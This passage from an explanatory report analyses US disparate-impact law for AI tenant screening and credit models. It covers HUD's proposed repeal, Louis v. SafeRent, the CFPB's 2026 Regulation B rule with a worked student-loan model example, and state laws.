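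HUD at first tried to skip public comment. In September 2025, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025), a coalition of groups that investigate housing discrimination, protested that HUD had sent a "Final Rule" to the White House for review without proposing it first. HUD then issued a proposal but allowed 30 days for comments instead of its usual 60. It argued that the change would affect nobody's rights and that people had already commented at length. Its 2019 proposal alone had drawn about 45,758 comments.

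Mugge-Durum, Lam and Akinwumi (2026), in *At-Risk Communities & the Proposed HUD Rule*, used four language models to sort 592 of the new comments and found that the vast majority opposed the repeal. All three work for the Alliance, which also opposes it, and a count of comments mostly measures who organised. Among the supporters, the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Backs HUD's Rescinding Disparate Impact Liability Rule* (2026) objects that owners could be punished for decisions about their own property made without discriminatory intent. This fairly describes liability without intent, but the objection applies as much to *Inclusive Communities* as to HUD's rule. NCSHA (2026), which represents state housing finance agencies, suggested clarifying the 2013 rule instead.

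HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the 2013 standard is still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

### A tenant-screening score under both laws

Suppose a nonprofit runs transitional housing with a Justice Department grant. It buys applicants' scores from a screening company and rejects anyone below a cut-off. The share of applicants who meet the cut-off is 70% for white applicants and 45% for Black applicants. Most of the gap arises because the score counts old debts unrelated to rent.

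Before December 2025, a rejected applicant could complain to the Justice Department under Title VI, and the department could investigate the effects of the cut-off. The department now needs evidence that the nonprofit meant to exclude Black applicants. The applicant herself could not sue over the effects under Title VI before or after the repeal.

She can sue under the Fair Housing Act. She would have to show that the cut-off causes the gap, and the nonprofit would probably answer that it needs some way to predict who will pay. She might then propose a score based on rent payments alone. If HUD repeals its regulation, the court will rely on earlier decisions for these steps.

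If the nonprofit's grant came from HUD, another route would be HUD's own Title VI regulation, which has an effects standard for the housing it funds and is separate from its Fair Housing Act rule. In August 2026, HUD proposed to delete that standard too, adopting the Justice Department's reasoning (HUD, 2026). The comment period closed on 9 October (Williams, 2026, *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations*).

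HUD's repeal would matter more to tenants than the Justice Department's. HUD gave out about $170 billion in grants and subsidies from 2023 to 2025, more than eleven times as much per year as the Justice Department. It also closed 585 Title VI investigations and compliance reviews in those three years.

| Law | Who would act | Can they act on the score's unequal effects alone? (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
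| Fair Housing Act | Rejected applicant, in court | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* |
| Fair Housing Act | HUD | Yes, but HUD has made such claims a low priority |
| Title VI | Rejected applicant, in court | No, since *Sandoval* |
| Title VI | Justice Department, for its own grants | No, since 10 December 2025 |
| Title VI | HUD, for its own grants | Yes, until HUD completes its proposed repeal |

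### Louis v. SafeRent

Renters have already sued under the Fair Housing Act over a screening score. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in 2021 and offered evidence that she had paid her rent on time for years. The landlord turned her down because of her score from the company SafeRent. She and other plaintiffs sued in 2022. They argued that the score put Black and Hispanic voucher holders at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to renting, and did not account for vouchers, which pay much of the rent.

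SafeRent replied that landlords make the decisions, much as Workday has argued about employers. In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act proceed. The company settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing and accepted limits on how it scores voucher holders. Kelley approved the settlement in November 2024, so no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

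HUD's repeal would not have prevented this lawsuit, but the plaintiffs had federal help they would probably not get today. In January 2023, the Justice Department and HUD filed a joint brief arguing that the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening companies.

In a related Texas case in 2019, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by the same Dallas nonprofit against landlords who refused vouchers, because the nonprofit had not adequately alleged that the landlords' policy caused the racial disparity. HUD's 2013 rule was in force at the time but did not make courts apply the test uniformly, so repealing it may change less in court than either side suggests.

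### What renters lose

HUD had stepped back from these cases well before it proposed the repeal. On 16 September 2025, a day after the EEOC's memo, it revoked fair housing enforcement guidance and deprioritised claims based on discriminatory effects, according to the National Housing Conference's *Housing groups express serious concerns about HUD's disparate impact standard*. The Conference notes that HUD has a legal duty to investigate complaints that meet the Act's requirements, and says that staff cuts had already crippled the office responsible.

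HUD's guidance had included two documents from 2024 on automated systems. In one, HUD warned landlords and screening companies that both could be liable for a discriminatory screening system, and advised them to use only relevant records and let applicants correct mistakes. In the other, it warned that software that decides who sees a housing advertisement can discriminate even if the advertiser did not request this. The Conference's description of the memo is broad enough to include both documents, so HUD has probably withdrawn them.

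Renters can manage without HUD somewhat better than workers can without the EEOC. They can sue without first filing a complaint with the agency, they have two years to do so, and the Fair Housing Act does not limit damages to cases of intentional discrimination. But a renter who sees only her own rejection, like the woman the résumé screener turned down, does not know the pass rates, which a HUD investigator could have requested at no cost to her.

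It is hard to tell how many pending cases HUD has dropped, partly because HUD says it does not track which of its Title VI investigations involve only disparate impact. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), HUD and the Justice Department also refused to share their complaint data for 2025, for the first time since the annual series began in 1996. Private fair housing groups and the Justice Department together handled 20,805 complaints that year, down from 24,001 in 2024. The Alliance warns against reading the drop as a fall in discrimination, because most of the private groups had to cut services after the administration's attempts to defund them.

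## What did the CFPB change for lenders that use AI, and what can states still enforce?

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule removing the disparate-impact test from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The rule matters little for mortgages, because borrowers can still sue over unequal effects under the Fair Housing Act. For credit cards, car loans, student loans and most small-business loans, a borrower now has to argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself allows such a claim, and the CFPB says it does not. Plaintiffs have challenged the rule in two federal courts. Several states have strengthened the basis for disparate-impact claims in their own laws.

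### From proposal to rule

The CFPB stopped enforcing the disparate-impact test well before repealing it. In April 2025, a week before Trump signed the order, the bureau's chief legal officer told staff to pursue racial discrimination in lending only in cases with proof of intent and identified victims. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its examination handbook and told examiners to stop looking for it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many state banks, also removed it from its manual. Examiners can inspect models and loan files that outsiders don't see, so ending these checks may have reduced scrutiny of AI lending more than the loss of a few enforcement cases did.

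The CFPB proposed the repeal in November 2025 and allowed about a month for comments, including Thanksgiving. It received about 64,500 comments, most opposed to the repeal. Orrick's *Attorneys general pen letter against CFPB’s amendments to Regulation B* (2025) describes an opposing letter from 21 attorneys general. The bureau then adopted the rule as proposed.

Since 1977, Regulation B had said that Congress intended an "effects test", taken from *Griggs*, "to be applicable to a creditor's determination of creditworthiness". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaced that statement with one saying that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is illegal only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group.

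In a smaller change that bears directly on AI, the CFPB deleted the official commentary's warning that borrowers could use the effects test to challenge neutral factors in credit scoring systems. The commentary still says that these systems generally "treat all applicants objectively".

The rule also counts only words and images as unlawful discouragement of applicants, so it leaves out decisions such as where to open branches. It also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for people they would otherwise turn down.

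### What "on the basis of" means

The CFPB bases its case against disparate-impact liability on the wording of ECOA. The Act makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex, age and other traits. It has no counterpart to the Fair Housing Act wording that the Supreme Court relied on in *Inclusive Communities*, or to the phrase "otherwise adversely affect" in Title VII.

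Opponents answer that "on the basis of" refers to effects, because the Court used those words in *Griggs*. This argument is weak because, as the CFPB points out, the Court used "because of" and "on the basis of" interchangeably there, and a reader can't tell from either phrase whether a plaintiff must prove intent.

Supporters of disparate-impact claims under ECOA have a better argument from another part of *Inclusive Communities*. The Court held that section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, also allows disparate-impact claims, even though it has no phrase about effects. Its wording is close to ECOA's. The CFPB replies that section 805 includes an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has no such exemption. That is a real difference, but the Court also relied on an earlier case in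 which it had read similar words to allow disparate-impact claims.

Congress told judges setting punitive damages to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional, and opponents infer that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB says the provision may refer to degrees of intent. It could have answered more simply that a lender can also violate ECOA by accidentally failing to send a required notice.

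The opponents have the stronger historical argument. A Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and named *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve Board, which was then responsible for Regulation B, added the effects test the next year, and the test stayed for 49 years. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

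The CFPB gives little weight to committee reports or to later Congresses' inaction. Some of its supporters add that the 1976 report came two years after the original ban, but Congress re-enacted the whole Act in 1976, so the report describes the text now in force. It is unclear how much that will matter to judges who put a statute's wording first. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

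### Why judges need not follow the agency

Since *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to agencies, but they may still give some respect to an agency's reading of a statute, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and kept to it. The Board's 1977 reading fits that description much better than the CFPB's 2026 reading. The bureau accepts that courts are the "ultimate arbiters". One industry commenter wanted the bureau to delete the effects test without further comment and leave the question to judges, but the bureau refused.

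The appeals courts have also not settled whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two have accepted such claims, with limited discussion, and two have assumed without deciding that they are allowed. In February 2026 the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi to rule them out. The court upheld judgment for the defendants in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026) describes this only as a ruling that the trial judge did not abuse their discretion. The Chamber would surely have announced it if the court had ruled out disparate-impact claims, so the court probably left that question open.

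The executive branch agrees on this question. On 12 June 2026, three days after the opinion on Title VII, the Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) reached the same conclusion as the CFPB. The department wrote this opinion for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders.

A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA, but NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that she would have to persuade the court to reject the CFPB's reading of the statute. Even if she did, she might collect nothing, because ECOA protects a lender that acts in good faith in conformity with a CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders will probably claim that protection for decisions they have made since July 2026. A borrower could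 reply that the CFPB did not tell anyone to use a particular scoring model, and it isn't clear who would win.

### Two lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They say the repeal contradicts ECOA and that the bureau gave no example of a lender balancing its loans by race. They also object to the short comment period and the lack of a small-business review panel, and they dispute Russell Vought's authority to act as director.

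Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders find and reduce discrimination in their models, and say they have already lost work because of the rule. They have a commercial interest in the effects test. That interest may help them in court, because lost business is the kind of concrete injury that Leah Cross could not show when she sued the EEOC.

The plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to block the rule before it took effect. Consumer Finance Monitor reports a schedule in which both sides ask her to decide the case without a trial, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027.

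The civil rights organisation National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, lists the same three targets: the effects test, discouragement and special purpose credit programmes. The case is at an early stage.

If either judge vacates the rule, the old wording would normally return nationwide, but the CFPB could still decline to bring cases under it. If a judge rules only that the CFPB followed the wrong procedure, the meaning of ECOA will remain unsettled.

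### A model without race

Regulation B bars lenders from using race as an input to a credit score, but other inputs can be correlated with race. Suppose a lender that refinances student loans uses a model to predict who will repay. One input, the default rate among former students of the applicant's college, slightly improves the predictions. In this lender's data, Black applicants more often went to colleges with high default rates, so the model lowers the scores of many who have never missed a payment themselves.

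To search for a less discriminatory alternative, the lender trains other versions of the model. It can drop an input, change how much an input counts, or set the training software to penalise gaps between groups as well as wrong predictions. It then tests each version on past loans kept out of the training data. Accuracy in the table is how often a version ranks a borrower who repaid above one who defaulted, so random guessing would score 50%. The lender has 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants and approves 5,640 people with every version.

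| Version of the model | Accuracy | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 78.0% | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| Without the college default rate | 77.8% | 58.5% | 48% | 10.5 points |
| Retrained to narrow the gap | 75.5% | 57% | 54% | 3 points |

Under the effects test, the lender would have had trouble defending its current model, because the second version predicts almost as well and has a much smaller gap. The lender could probably have refused the third version, because it would lead to more defaults. Under the new rule, the current model is unlawful only if the lender uses the college default rate to disadvantage Black borrowers.

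The example also shows the CFPB's concern, because a lender that switches to the second version approves 120 more Black applicants and 120 fewer white ones. The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that credit is not zero-sum, since a lender can approve one creditworthy person without refusing another. That is often true, but not for a lender with a fixed amount to lend.

Real searches rely on incomplete data. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, so analysts estimate it, often from surnames and addresses. Lenders also can't know whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Still, CFPB examiners reported in January 2025 that they had tried open-source tools on credit card lenders' scoring models and found alternatives that seemed to narrow the gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well.

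It is harder to say how much accuracy a lender should have to give up to make its lending fairer. The old commentary's test was whether another method would serve the lender's needs "as well", but it did not define how close the results had to be. The AI lender Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the fairness of its lending, and by 2024 the two had reached an impasse over this tradeoff.

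The CFPB argues that disparate-impact liability may burden AI developers and hold back models that could expand access to credit. The Innovation Council, whose members include affected companies such as Upstart, Block and Chime, disagreed, telling the bureau that such liability promotes a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination".

Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep testing their results by group. It declined, partly because it thought the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also warned in the rule that lenders trying to avoid disparate-impact liability may treat people differently by race. A lender that runs the search described above is therefore in much the same position as an employer that audits its hiring tool. Dropping an input for everyone is probably safer than setting different cut-offs for different groups.

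### What lenders still have to do

Lenders still may not discriminate on purpose. The Fair Housing Act also applies to home equity loans and to loans for repairing or improving a home, as NCLC notes, so borrowers can challenge the effects of the models used for those loans too. Mortgage lenders have to report data on their applicants, including race, and much of it is public. Outsiders can check that data for gaps in approval rates, but they have no comparable data for credit cards or car loans.

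A lender must also still tell a refused applicant the main reasons for its decision, whether or not it used AI. Title VII gives rejected job applicants no such right, so a refused loan applicant is somewhat better off than the woman turned down by the résumé screener. A loan applicant whose notice listed her college as a reason would at least know what to challenge.

### What states can enforce

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in a case much like the student-loan example. She alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. She relied on both ECOA and state consumer-protection law, which the CFPB cannot amend. Because the case settled,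 no court ruled on her allegations.

In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance saying that civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will enforce them. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, says the guidance covers employment, housing, lending, education and healthcare. Guidance creates no new liability, so what each attorney general can do depends mostly on their own state's laws.

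State disparate-impact laws vary. New York amended its Human Rights Law in December 2025 so that a practice's discriminatory effect can establish a violation without proof of motive, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules the same month. Maryland wrote discriminatory effects into its fair housing law in May 2026. A similar effort in Delaware stalled, according to the *September White Paper* (2026), which AFSA, a lenders' trade group, published to track state lending laws.

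Some state rules specifically cover automated decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for one. Under California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, an employer's efforts to test for bias are relevant when a worker sues. This gives employers there a reason to run the audits that the federal government has made riskier.

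Texas chose the opposite standard in its AI law, which has also been in force since January 2026. A developer or user violates the law only if they intend to discriminate, and a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent, the National Law Review reports. If the employer using the résumé screener were in Texas, the rejected woman could not rely on the unequal pass rates alone under that law, though she could still sue under Title VII. Colorado passed a broad law on AI in hiring, housing and lending in 2024, then postponed it the next year before it took effect.

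### Can Washington stop the states?

ECOA leaves state credit-discrimination laws in place unless they are inconsistent with it, and it bars the CFPB from treating a state law as inconsistent if that law gives applicants greater protection. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act also leave room for stricter state laws. A challenge arising from the attorney general's review of state laws under section 7 of the order is therefore more likely to succeed on constitutional grounds than on ordinary preemption. If it is unconstitutional for Congress to pressure employers into decisions based on race, the same argument would apply to a state legislature.

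States have less access to national banks. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a state attorney general can sue a national bank to enforce state fair-lending law but cannot inspect its files as a federal examiner would. The Comptroller's examiners can inspect those files but have stopped looking for disparate impact.

Federal money is another source of pressure. HUD pays state and local agencies to investigate housing complaints, and a group of states led by California and Illinois has sued over its guidance on that funding. According to the National Law Review, the states say HUD bars the agencies from pursuing disparate-impact claims even where state law allows them.

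In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order cannot override a state law, but The Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) notes that he was pushing Congress to override state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. A federal ban on AI-specific state rules could displace the Illinois provision on hiring, but it might not affect New York's amendment, which applies to any discriminatory practice, whether or not it involves software.
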